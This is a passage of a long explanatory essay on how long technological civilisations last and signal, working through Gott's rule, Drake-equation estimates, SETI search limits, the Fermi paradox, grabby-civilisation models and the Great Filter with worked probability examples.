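Whitmire raised this problem in 2017. He calculated that a species making the same estimate 1,000 years from now would predict a lifetime below 5,000 years, and one making it in a million years would predict less than 5 million. He thought this mattered only if species usually survive that long, which is the point in dispute. In his 2018 letter, he replied as he had about being first. Because we are typical of young species by definition, he widened the reference class to technological species of all ages.

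Whitmire's analogies are meant to show that a member of a narrow class is often typical of the wider one. College students aged 18 to 22 are typical in age among students, and their ages also fall within the middle 95 per cent for the whole population. If people's ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80, the middle 95 per cent runs from 2 to 78, which includes 87.5 per cent of children aged up to 16. He concedes that infants would not fit.

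Infants are the right comparison if species last a long time. A species that applies Gott's rule to itself at age 100 and goes on to live for a million years is at the same stage as a three-day-old baby who will live for 80 years. If three-day-old babies could apply the rule, each would be 97.5 per cent sure of dying within four months, and nearly all would be wrong.

To see how much it matters when we ask the question, suppose that a signalling phase lasts either 200 years or a million years, and that we initially think the two equally likely. We then learn that we are within the first 100 years of our own phase.

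| When a species asks the question | Chance of being within the first 100 years if the phase lasts 200 years | Chance if it lasts a million years | Odds in favour of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a random moment in the whole phase | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 to 1 |
| At a random moment in the first 1,000 years, or in the whole phase if it is shorter | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 5 to 1 |
| Always at about age 100 | certain | certain | 1 to 1 |

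Which row applies depends on when species ask about the lifetimes of civilisations, and widening the reference class does not settle that. Whitmire's account is close to the last row, since he says that such questions "are guaranteed to be asked relatively soon" after a species acquires modern technology. But a long-lived species might keep asking them. If its members were still asking after half a million years, our early date would be some evidence that we don't belong to such a species.

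Caves's correction gives the same even odds in a different way. Suppose 200-year and million-year phases are equally likely to begin. At a random moment in the Galaxy's history, a given million-year phase is 5,000 times as likely to be in progress as a given 200-year one, which exactly cancels the 5,000 to 1 in the table. The odds of 5,000 to 1 are therefore correct only for someone who still considers the two lengths equally likely after allowing for the phase being in progress.

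### Why the average matters more than the typical case

Even if most signalling phases are short, L may be large. L is an average, and a few very long phases can dominate it.

Suppose that 99 per cent of civilisations signal for 200 years and 1 per cent for 10 million. The average is

$$0.99 \times 200 + 0.01 \times 10{,}000{,}000 \approx 100{,}200\ \text{years}$$

If a new civilisation appears every 1,000 years, about 100 exist at any time, and 99.8 per cent of them are long-lived. If all civilisations were short-lived, the average would be 0.2. Even if only one in 50,000 lasted 10 million years, long-lived civilisations would make up half of those existing. Kipping and colleagues compare this to an old forest, where trees that live for more than 1,000 years might be 1 per cent of all those that ever grow but 10 per cent of those standing.

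Whitmire makes the same point with a more extreme example, in which 99 per cent of species last 100 years and 1 per cent last a billion. The average lifetime is then 10 million years, which he says would mean about a million technological species in the Galaxy today, using common estimates for the other factors. He concludes that his argument limits the typical lifetime but not L. However, the example undermines his argument, because his reference class is the species that exist now. In his example, nearly all of these are long-lived, and only about one in 100,000 is less than 100 years old. If we have to be typical of existing species, long-lived species must be extremely rare or absent, and L is small too. If we can be as atypical as his example requires, he has no reason to think the typical lifetime is short.

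Much therefore depends on how quickly long phases become rarer. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, describe this with a single number, α, by making the probability of a lifetime L proportional to

$$L^{-\alpha}$$

They argue that α is probably above 1 for signals that need power, because a transmitter uses more energy the longer it runs. They also expect signals to follow Lindy's law, under which a technology's remaining life tends to grow in proportion to its age. This requires α to be above 2 if the law refers to average remaining life, or above 1 if it refers to the median. The table shows what their formula implies if every phase lasts between 100 years and 1 billion years.

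| α | Median lifetime | Average lifetime | Share of phases that last over a million years | Share of existing civilisations whose phase will last over a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (every order of magnitude equally likely) | 316,000 years | 62 million years | 43% | 99.9% |
| 2 (the prior behind Gott's rule) | 200 years | 1,600 years | 1 in 10,000 | 43% |
| 3 | 141 years | 200 years | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |

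Gott's rule thus allows for more long-lived civilisations than it seems to. It gives a civilisation in our position about a one in 10,000 chance of lasting a million years, but on the same assumptions more than two fifths of the civilisations existing at any time would last that long. A modest change in α would make nearly all of them long-lived or nearly all short-lived, and nobody has measured α.

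### Past civilisations as a guide

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, thinks human history offers plenty of evidence about L. In *Are We Alone in the Cosmos?* (2022), he notes that astronomers' guesses range from 10 years to 10 million, with an average of about 50,000. He found that 60 civilisations, from Sumer and the dynasties of Egypt to modern states, lasted 420.5 years on average. The 28 since the fall of Rome averaged only 304.5 years. His other values for the Drake equation give 0.008 new civilisations a year, so replacing 50,000 years with 420.5 cuts the number in the Galaxy from 400 to about three.

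Shermer reports the main objection, that once a species has radio, the knowledge passes from one civilisation to the next. He replies that particular states fund and carry out searches, and that contact will not happen if the state doing so collapses. This is a fair point about a single research programme, but L is how long a planet goes on signalling, whoever does it. For example, radio transmissions from Soviet territory continued after the Soviet Union ended in 1991.

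In Shermer's data, 60 civilisations lasted an average of 420 years each, yet Earth has had civilisations almost continuously since the first ones arose. Their lifetimes add up to 25,234 years within a span of roughly 5,000 years, so about five existed at a time on average. His list also includes six modern states of Europe and America, and the lifetimes of those that still exist are unfinished, like our signalling phase.

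We could equally take species as the reference class. Gott gives the average lifetime of a mammal species as 2 million years, nearly 5,000 times Shermer's average for civilisations. Neither reference class is obviously the better guide, because a nuclear war could end radio without ending humanity, and a state can disappear with little effect on technology.

The shape of the distribution of lifetimes matters as well as the average. Kipping and colleagues found that the lifetimes of past human civilisations fit a constant yearly risk of ending, with an average lifetime of 336 years, though they warn that the sample is not representative. At that rate, 5 per cent of civilisations would last 1,000 years but only one in 8 trillion would last 10,000. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models the danger from advanced biotechnology with a similarly steep decline,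 in which only one civilisation in 10²⁴ survives for 80 times the median, or 8,000 years if the median were 100.

Such models leave almost no long-lived civilisations because the danger in them never goes away. With a median lifetime of 100 years and a constant risk, the average lifetime is 144 years. If one civilisation in a million escaped the danger and lasted a billion years, the average would rise to about 1,100 years. The models' conclusion therefore holds only if virtually no civilisation escapes the danger, which evidence from one species cannot establish.

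### Recovery, spread and remains

*The Case for Technosignatures* (Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2022) argues that humans are a poor guide to how long technology lasts, and that even Earth's technology might last much longer than its past suggests. A catastrophe would have to kill everyone to end technology for good, because survivors could redevelop it, though perhaps with fewer easily accessible resources. Humans are also the first species on Earth able to prevent some causes of their own extinction, for example by deflecting asteroids.

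Repeated collapse would reduce L but need not make it small. If a species repeatedly signalled for 1,000 years, collapsed, and took 9,000 years to recover, it would still signal for 100,000 years out of every million. Shermer's evidence that civilisations regularly fall is compatible with a large L, since people have repeatedly built new ones.

Technology can also spread beyond the planet where it began. When Wright and colleagues wrote, the Solar System had one planet with detectable life but four with working technology, because spacecraft were operating at Venus, Mars and Jupiter. A civilisation that settled other planets could survive the loss of its home planet. The Drake equation assumes that technology stays where it arose. If settlement between stars were common, the number of places with technology could in extreme cases be 10 billion times higher than the equation implies.

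Technology can remain detectable after its makers have died. Wright and colleagues suggest that large solar collectors on an airless world might stay recognisable for hundreds of millions of years. These would be technosignatures, but they would not raise N in the Drake equation, because a dead species is not a communicative civilisation. An automatic transmitter that kept working after its makers died would fall between passive remains and a communicative civilisation.

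These arguments concern what is possible and do not show how often it happens. They are mainly useful for countering the assumption that L must be short because Earth's signalling phase has been short so far.

A signalling phase can also end without disaster. Centauri Dreams' *Cellular Cosmic Isolation When the Universe Seeds Life but Civilizations Stay Silent* (2026) suggests that a civilisation may broadcast radio into space for only decades or centuries before switching to other means of communication. Its unintended signals would then stop, although it could still send deliberate ones.

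### How long a detected signal would last

Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, distinguish how long a signal or artefact lasts from how long its makers survive. The Pyramids have outlasted the civilisation that built them, and the two Voyager spacecraft might remain intact for millions of years even if humans die out. Balbi and Ćirković then ask how long a technosignature would have to last for us to have a reasonable chance of detecting it.

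Light takes at most about 100,000 years to reach Earth from anywhere in the Galaxy, so we can no longer detect any technosignature that ended longer ago than that. Since technosignatures could have begun at any time in about 10 billion years, nearly all the short ones will have ended too long ago for us to detect. Balbi and Ćirković simulated a million technosignatures within 1,000 light years of Earth, with every order of magnitude of duration up to a billion years equally likely. Almost all those still detectable lasted at least a million years.

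They also calculated how many technosignatures must have begun in that region over the Galaxy's history for us to expect one to be detectable today. If each lasts 1,000 years, about 10 million are needed, roughly one for every star there. If each lasts a million years, 10,000 are enough, and if each lasts a billion years, ten are enough.

Balbi and Ćirković acknowledge that their simulation does not show that million-year technosignatures exist. If the shortest duration is one year, their starting assumption already makes a third of all technosignatures last more than a million years. Without that assumption, Balbi and Grimaldi show that if α is 3 and durations can be as short as one year, a detected signal has a 95 per cent chance of lasting less than 20 years. The argument that anyone we hear from will be very old therefore works only if long-lived signals are not too rare.

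Balbi and Ćirković offer one way a few long-lived technosignatures could arise. In their model, the risk of a technosignature ending rises during a civilisation's first 1,000 years, stays constant until 10,000, and then falls, perhaps because the civilisation has learned to build self-maintaining machines. Half of the simulated technosignatures last less than about 800 years, but more than 1 per cent last over a million. About 30,000 technosignatures, instead of 10 million, would then be enough for one to be detectable within 1,000 light years. They present the model as an illustration, and the result depends on the assumption that the risk eventually falls.

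The lack of detections so far sets a separate limit on long-lived signallers, which *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (2026) considers particularly strong for radio.

### Long-lived but quiet

Civilisations might also last a long time without becoming easy to detect. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, proposes that technology everywhere levels off somewhat above our own. He points to signs of slowing progress on Earth, such as studies that find patents and scientific papers becoming less disruptive, and to energy use per person in the United States, which has fallen since 1979. A few decades of data from one species are weak evidence for a limit that would apply to every species for millions of years. He also argues that the outcome would be the same if the slowdown were temporary, since technology must eventually reach a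 physical limit.

Corbet argues that no civilisation would run a powerful beacon for long. The beacon would have to operate for as long as other civilisations took to emerge, and powering it would be a burden unless the civilisation had no other use for the energy. If it had to run for as long as a signal takes to cross the Galaxy, the civilisation might as well send probes, which could return more information. If he is right, we could detect only the stray radio signals that civilisations produce for their own purposes.

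Corbet's view still requires long lifetimes. He suggests about 100,000 civilisations in the Galaxy, a number he chose somewhat arbitrarily as the logarithmic midpoint between one and 10 billion. At Prantzos's rate of 0.1 new habitable planets a year, each civilisation would have to last a million years for 100,000 to exist at once, even if every such planet produced one.

He derives this picture from the principle of mediocrity, but it implies that we are unusual. If civilisations last much longer than ours has, he writes, essentially all of them will already have reached the technological limit. Even if advanced technology on Earth began in 1760, his earliest date, fewer than one in 3,000 civilisations that last a million years would be as young as ours. Whitmire avoids that conclusion by assuming that our age is typical, so he has to accept that civilisations are short-lived.

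## What does the silence of the sky add?

Astronomers have found no signal, probe or structure that they accept as artificial. This is compatible with Corbet's long-lived but quiet civilisations. What it rules out depends on what the searches could have found. A radio search can detect only civilisations whose signals are passing Earth at the time, whereas settlers, probes or large structures could remain from any period of the Galaxy's past.

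### What the searches could have detected

Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated the greatest distance at which telescopes like ours could detect an exact copy of our civilisation. For radio, they assumed an hour's observation with the Square Kilometre Array, a telescope now under construction.

| What the copy of Earth emits | Greatest distance at which we could detect it |
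|---|---|
| Planetary radar as strong as the Arecibo telescope's | 12,000 light years |
| NASA's transmissions to distant spacecraft | 65 light years |
| Laser signals to spacecraft | 5.9 light years |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution, using a planned space telescope | 5.7 light years |
| Mobile-phone networks | 4.0 light years |
| City lights, using a planned space telescope | 0.04 light years |

Nobody with our equipment could pick up our phone networks even from the nearest star, 4.2 light years away. Radar reaches much further because it concentrates its power. Arecibo's radar sent about a million watts into a beam that covered roughly one part in 20 million of the sky, and astronomers aimed it at planets and asteroids. Only someone who happened to be behind the target could have received it, and the signals have travelled only a few tens of light years so far.

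Earth's signalling fraction gave an estimate of 220 civilisations in the Galaxy, with the nearest about 3,000 light years away. If they resembled us, we could detect them only when one of their radar beams happened to sweep across Earth. Our failure to hear anything is therefore almost no evidence against them. It is better evidence against civilisations that are much more powerful than ours or are trying to attract attention.

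Astronomers have searched for only a tiny fraction of possible radio signals. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) treated these signals as an eight-dimensional volume, with dimensions including position in space, frequency, strength and time of arrival. They calculated that several large searches had together covered about the same fraction of this volume as a hot tub or small swimming pool is of the world's oceans. In 2010 Jill Tarter and colleagues had compared the fraction to a drinking glass of ocean water. Their figure ranged from 0.07 millilitres to 2,100 litres, depending on whether transmitters last for 100 years or 3 billion, according to *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019).

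These fractions don't give the chance that a search would have missed a civilisation. Most of the volume consists of weak or distant signals at frequencies that nobody has checked, and a civilisation that wanted us to notice it would make its signals easier to find. One species might also send many signals. Individual searches show more clearly what astronomers can exclude. One search of 692 nearby stars would have detected a steady, narrow signal between 1.1 and 1.9 gigahertz if it was at least a quarter as strong as Arecibo's radar. But Wright and colleagues calculate that the same search could not exclude a network of million-watt transmitters spaced about a light year apart and broadcasting continuously in all directions.

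### A broadcast is a shell

Signals that a civilisation broadcasts in all directions travel outward at the speed of light. If it transmits for 100 years and then stops, its signals form a hollow shell 100 light years thick, which keeps growing after the transmitter has gone silent. We could detect these signals only during the 100 years the shell takes to pass Earth.

Suppose the transmitter is 20,000 light years away and broadcasts for 100 years. If it started 20,050 years ago, Earth is now halfway through receiving the broadcast. If it started 30,000 years ago, the last of the broadcast passed Earth 9,900 years ago, before anyone here had radio.

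In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, published in February 2026, the physicists Sohrab Rahvar and Shahin Rouhani mistakenly claim that if a civilisation broadcast from anywhere in the Galaxy in the last 100,000 years, its signals should be reaching us now. Our telescopes could then give us a complete census of the civilisations that broadcast in that period. But from each star we now receive only the signals that left it at one particular time. If a 100-year broadcast began at a random moment in the last 100,000 years, the chance that it is passing Earth today is about 0.1 per cent. For a 5,000-year broadcast, the chance is about 5 per cent. The claim holds only for broadcasts that last about 100,000 years or more.

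Rahvar and Rouhani's main result is that civilisations last no more than about 5,000 years if they are common. It does not come from search data. They assume a million habitable planets, each of which produces one technological civilisation during a habitable period of 5 billion years. The number existing at any time is then

$$N = 1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{L}{5{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{L}{5{,}000}$$

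They interpret the lack of contact as meaning that N is at most one, and so L is at most 5,000 years. This limit is inversely proportional to the number of planets. Their plausible range of 100,000 to 10 million planets gives limits from 50,000 years down to 500. With the 300 million planets used earlier for Sun-like stars, the limit would be 17 years, which our own signalling phase has already exceeded. At least one assumption would then have to be wrong, most likely the assumption that every habitable planet produces technology.

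Search data could not justify the requirement that N be at most one. On these assumptions, a new civilisation appears every 5,000 years. If astronomers had detected every signal to reach Earth for 65 years and found none, they could exclude values of L above about 15,000 years with 95 per cent confidence. Actual searches have covered far less, so the real limit is much weaker. The paper acknowledges that civilisations lasting between 5,000 and 100,000 years could overlap without finding each other.

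A similar calculation by Civiletti (2025), in *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI*, makes the silence look more significant. Treating the Galaxy as a flat disc, he finds that the chance of a single shell covering Earth is about 0.6 times the shell's thickness divided by the Galaxy's radius. If one civilisation appeared every year and each signalled for about 630 years, we would have a 99 per cent chance of having detected at least one.

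This understates the case in one respect. Civiletti multiplies the chance by the 630 civilisations that exist at once and gets about five signals passing Earth. But the signal shells of extinct civilisations are still crossing the Galaxy, and including them raises the number to 630. The weak point is his assumption that we detect every signal that reaches us. Given Sheikh and colleagues' distances, 630 signals like ours could be passing Earth now without anyone noticing.

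### Sixty years without a signal

Grimaldi (2023), in *Inferring the rate of technosignatures from 60 yr of nondetection*, asked what would follow if no artificial signal at all had crossed Earth in the 60 years since searches began. New shells reach Earth at the same average rate as civilisations start transmitting, however long each broadcast lasts. If b is the number of new broadcasts per year in the whole Galaxy, and Earth is in a gap between signals, the chance that the gap lasts more than 60 years is

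$$e^{-60b}$$

Such a gap would be practically impossible if a new broadcast began every year, but would have a 55 per cent chance if one began every century. Grimaldi obtains an upper limit of one to five new broadcasts per century in the whole Galaxy, depending on how optimistic the prior is. The median wait for the next signal to cross Earth would then be 60 years under the most optimistic prior and 1,800 years under the least optimistic. If half of all broadcasts were narrow beams, the upper limits would double, because such beams usually miss Earth.

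A limit of five broadcasts per century is low compared with some earlier estimates. The strict case of Westby and Conselice implies that about 355 million planets produce civilisations over a billion years, or about 36 new civilisations per century. If no signal has crossed Earth and civilisations broadcast in all directions, at most about one in seven of those planets can have produced a signalling civilisation.

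Longer broadcasts also make it less likely that Earth is in a gap to begin with. Taking both considerations together, the chance of 60 years with no signal crossing Earth is

$$e^{-b(L + 60)}$$

where L is the average length of a broadcast.

All this assumes that no signal has crossed Earth, which the searches have not established. Grimaldi calls this a hypothesis and has since examined the alternative. *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species* (Grimaldi, 2026) supposes that some signals did cross Earth in the past 65 years, but astronomers missed them because they were too faint, came at the wrong frequency or looked natural. This should be encouraging, since some of the signals would probably still be arriving.

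The encouragement is slight, because a missed signal could have come from anywhere in the Galaxy, whereas the signals easiest to detect come from nearby. In Grimaldi's model of the Galaxy, only about one transmitter in 5,000 is within 1,000 light years of Earth. By his formula, we would need to have missed about 16,000 signals or more for there to be a 95 per cent chance that a signal from within that distance is arriving now. For a radius of a few hundred light years, the required number of missed signals exceeds the number of habitable planets in the region. Five missed signals would be enough if we could detect signals from the whole Galaxy.

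This might not hold if transmitters cluster near Earth or their numbers rose suddenly in the recent past, but no evidence supports either idea. Grimaldi concludes that if we have missed signals, the best hope is to search out to several thousand light years, and that even then only a few would be detectable.

### How likely was contact?

Spahn and Teufl published a model in November 2026 that accounts for distance, timing and evolution together. Each habitable planet in the model is in one of four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life or "Space Age", in which it can send and receive signals between stars. It spends a random length of time in each stage, then advances or falls back. Spahn and Teufl use the model to calculate the chance that a signal from any planet within 500 light years has reached Earth during the 65 years in which we could have received it.

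Their example follows Earth's history where it can. The average planet spends 500 million years without life, 4 billion with primitive life, a million with intelligent life and 1,000 in the Space Age. Each time it leaves one of the last three stages, it has a 10 per cent chance of a serious setback, and the chance that all life dies out is higher around red dwarfs. One star in five has a habitable planet, which gives about 420,000 such planets within 500 light years.

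The estimated chance of contact is 0.23. Within 300 light years it is 0.055, and within 100 it is only 0.002, because the number of planets grows as the cube of the distance. Spahn and Teufl think 0.23 is arguably high enough to make the lack of contact a paradox. This seems too strong, since the same assumptions give a more than three in four chance of silence.

The result is very sensitive to the risk of setbacks after intelligence has evolved. If that risk is 1 per cent instead of 10, contact becomes close to certain, because a planet in this model can have many Space Ages. In the original example, a planet whose Space Age ends has an 81 per cent chance of starting another about a million years later without first losing intelligent life, so it has about five Space Ages on average. With the lower risk it has about 50. If we keep the lower risk but shorten the average Space Age to 100 years,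 the chance of contact falls to at most 0.43, and making red dwarfs much more hostile as well reduces it to 0.16.

Spahn and Teufl therefore assumed several values for the share of stars with habitable planets, from 10 to 60 per cent. For each value, they tried 100,000 random combinations of these numbers and calculated an upper bound on the chance of contact for each combination. Among combinations in which technology takes about 4.5 billion years to appear and the Space Age lasts between 100 and 10,000 years on average, the median bound is 0.034. It rises from 0.009 to 0.054 with the share of stars that have habitable planets. They conclude that if Earth's history is typical, we should not have expected to hear from anyone.

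Their low estimate of 0.034 depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is the 500-light-year range, which they chose as a generous guess between the reach of stray radio noise and that of deliberate beams. Doubling it would bring in up to eight times as many planets and raise the estimate to about 0.27. The second is that the average Space Age lasts no more than 10,000 years. If it could last up to 10 million years, with every order of magnitude equally likely, a typical value would be about 30 times longer, and we should expect about one signal to have arrived.

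Another assumption has the opposite effect. The model assumes that Earth has listened in every direction, almost continuously, for 65 years, and would have recognised any signal from within range. Actual searches have been far less thorough, so the real chance of having detected a signal is lower than the model's figures.

### Civilisations that spread

Michael Hart called the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth "Fact A", and thought that a single spacefaring civilisation, at any time in the Galaxy's history, would have been enough to prevent it. Unlike a search for radio signals, his argument does not depend on anyone listening at the right time, because settlers who arrived a billion years ago might still be here.

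In Crawford's optimistic case, only about 1,000 civilisations exist today and the nearest is probably several thousand light years away, so it is not surprising that we have heard nothing. But the same case includes ten billion past civilisations. If just one in a billion of them had spread through the Galaxy, ten would have done so, and Earth shows no obvious sign of any. Crawford also points out that Earth has had a visible biosphere for billions of years, which would have given others a reason to come.

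Crawford sees two possible explanations. One is the "zoo hypothesis", that other civilisations know about Earth and deliberately leave it alone. The other is that civilisations have been very rare throughout the Galaxy's history. He doubts the zoo hypothesis would hold if civilisations were common, because many independent ones would all have to obey the same rule. He therefore concludes that they have been rare.

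Hart's critics reply that a civilisation could spread widely without settling here. Wright and colleagues point out that people have had aircraft for decades and can fly across the world in a day or so, yet most places on Earth show no obvious sign of human presence. Probes could likewise have visited the Solar System without leaving obvious signs, and we have hardly looked for them. The comparison works for a brief visit, but Earth has been available for 4.5 billion years, and Hart's argument requires only that one visitor in that time would have stayed.

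*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* reviews other objections. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that expansion would be slow and uneven. Later simulations have shown that settlement can leave large empty regions, partly because some worlds may be less habitable and colonists would pass them over. That matters less for Frank Tipler's self-replicating machines, which do not need a habitable planet. Sagan and Newman also suggested that some civilisations would build machines to hunt down the replicators, but in a later simulation this did not reduce the replicators' numbers much.

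The strength of such objections depends on the number of civilisations. If ten billion have existed, whatever stopped them from reaching us must have worked almost without exception. If only 1,000 have existed and each had a one in 1,000 chance of settling the Galaxy, there is a 37 per cent chance that none did. Hart's argument is therefore strong evidence against billions of civilisations having existed in the Galaxy, but weak evidence against a few hundred.

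### Expansion between galaxies

Hanson and colleagues extend the argument to the whole universe. They imagine "grabby" civilisations, which all expand in every direction at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and never disappear unless another grabby civilisation displaces them. No new grabby civilisation can arise in a region that one already controls.

They introduced this idea to explain why humans appeared so early in the life of the universe. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last around 2,000 times as long. By the hard-steps formula, planets that stay habitable for longer are much more likely to produce technology, so most technological species should appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. If planets can stay habitable for a trillion years, fewer than 1 per cent of these species would appear as early as we did.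 Grabby civilisations explain our early date because, if they will soon fill the universe, any species that evolves independently must do so before they arrive.

The model has three unknowns, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from an observation:

- They take the number of hard steps from the dates of major events in Earth's history, with six as their middle estimate.
- They set the rate at which grabby civilisations appear by assuming that our own date is typical of the dates at which such civilisations begin.
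- They infer a speed of more than half that of light from the fact that we see none. As in Olson's model, slower expansion would leave more of them visible, here as huge patches in the sky.

On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and our descendants would meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

The estimates also limit how many quiet civilisations there can be, if grabby ones develop from quiet ones. Quiet civilisations must outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one for even one other quiet civilisation ever to have existed in our Galaxy. The ratio must be above 10 million to one for one to be active now, even if each lasts a million years. The first ratio grows in proportion to the number of civilisations, so Crawford's ten billion would need a ratio of about 100 trillion to one.

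This is an ingenious use of very little evidence, but each part of it is open to challenge. Mills and colleagues dispute the hard steps. If planets around small stars are uninhabitable, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict, much of the puzzle about our date disappears. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path like Earth's, and that other settings, such as ocean worlds, might avoid many of the problems. Our date is a fair sample only if we might plausibly become grabby ourselves. The empty sky cannot confirm the model either, because Hanson and colleagues already used it to set the speed of expansion.

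Kipping tried to avoid some of these disputes with a simpler model in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, published in June 2026. He leaves out hard steps and keeps only a rate at which galaxies launch waves of self-replicating machines, or anything else that spreads and makes regions unsuitable for new observers. The other two quantities are the speed of the waves and the date at which the first could start. If X is the average number of waves that would have reached a given galaxy by now, the share of galaxies already taken over is

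$$1 - e^{-X}$$

If waves travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, the average wave would by now have swept through roughly 700,000 galaxies. About one launch per million galaxies, or one per 10¹⁷ stars, would therefore fill half the universe, and ten per million would fill 99.9 per cent of it. At nearly the speed of light, one launch per billion galaxies would fill half. If the first waves could not start until 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, waves at a tenth of the speed of light would still need only one launch per 240,000 galaxies to fill half.

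These numbers limit only this kind of expansion. Even if each galaxy had produced 1,000 technological species, the universe could still be less than half full if fewer than one species in a billion ever launched such a wave. The model also assumes that a wave never stops, slows down or changes its behaviour over billions of years. Kipping presents the model's simplicity as deliberate, because fewer assumptions mean fewer weak points, but this assumption is a large one.

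The observation selection effect is a further difficulty. Even if waves had filled 99.9 per cent of the universe, new species could evolve only in the remainder, and each would find its surroundings untouched. Kipping accepts that under the self-sampling assumption, our existence in an empty region is weak evidence of how much of the universe is full. Under the self-indication assumption, he finds that the most favoured filled fraction is about 63 per cent, which balances a large number of species against the room they need to evolve.

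Astronomers can look for some kinds of expansion directly. Wright and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of 100,000 galaxies, which found none with a civilisation using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. They call this a weak limit, since it excludes only civilisations using close to the maximum possible. Light from distant galaxies is also old, so an expansion that started recently would not show up.

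### The Great Filter

Robin Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The filter could be one very improbable step or several, before or after the development of technology. An empty sky shows only the combined effect of these steps.

Grimaldi's formula shows why radio silence cannot separate the birth rate of broadcasts, b, from their lifetime, L. If searches had been perfect and no signal had crossed Earth in 60 years, b(L + 60) would be at most about 3, with 95 per cent confidence. For broadcasts much longer than 60 years, this is effectively a limit on bL, and many different pairs of values satisfy it.

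| Average signalling phase | Most frequent rate of new civilisations that fits | Most that could have existed in 10 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | One every 53 years | 190 million |
| 10,000 years | One every 3,400 years | 3 million |
| 1 million years | One every 330,000 years | 30,000 |
| 100 million years | One every 33 million years | 300 |

Hart's argument applies to the last column. The more civilisations have existed, the less likely each must have been to spread. This makes the top row harder to believe, unless short-lived civilisations never settle other stars.

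The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2008 essay *Where Are They?* that our future depends on which factor is small. If civilisations are rare because life or intelligence hardly ever evolves, the filter is behind us and we have already been lucky. If they arise often but nearly always disappear before they spread, the filter is ahead, and we should expect to disappear too. Bostrom therefore hoped that Mars would turn out to be lifeless. Evidence that life had begun there independently would suggest that one of the early steps is easy, making it more likely that the filter is ahead of us. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news than microbes, because they would suggest that more of the early steps are easy.

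One reply is that an empty Galaxy is only weak evidence for a filter ahead, because the early steps could be improbable enough to explain it on their own. Suppose that the Galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets, that each has a chance e of producing a species like ours, and that each such species has a chance s of spreading through the Galaxy. To explain why the Galaxy is empty, e × s should be below about one in 10 billion. Suppose also that every order of magnitude of e is equally likely, from 1 down to 10⁻²², roughly the lowest value at which we should expect even one species like ours in the observable universe. The chance of an empty Galaxy is then 56 per cent in a hopeful case where s is one in 2, and 68 per cent in a bleak case where s is one in 1,000. An empty Galaxy therefore favours the bleak case by only 1.2 to 1.

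This reply does not remove Bostrom's concern about fossils. If biologists could show that e is at least 10⁻¹², the odds would rise to 2.2 to 1 in favour of the bleak case, and if they could show that it is at least 10⁻⁹, only the bleak case would remain.

The reply also fails for anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to high values of e because they imply more species in our position. The bleak case allows e to be 500 times higher than the hopeful case does before the Galaxy fills up, so under this assumption an empty Galaxy favours the bleak case by about 500 to 1. Hanson and colleagues note a similar effect in their model, where the assumption favours a larger ratio of quiet civilisations to grabby ones, and so a smaller chance that we will ever become grabby.

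But s is the chance of spreading, not of surviving. Hanson and colleagues think that in many of the futures where humans never expand, extinction or some permanent limit prevents us, but they accept that our descendants might not want to expand. Corbet's civilisations, whose technology levels off a little above ours, would have an s close to zero but could still last millions of years.
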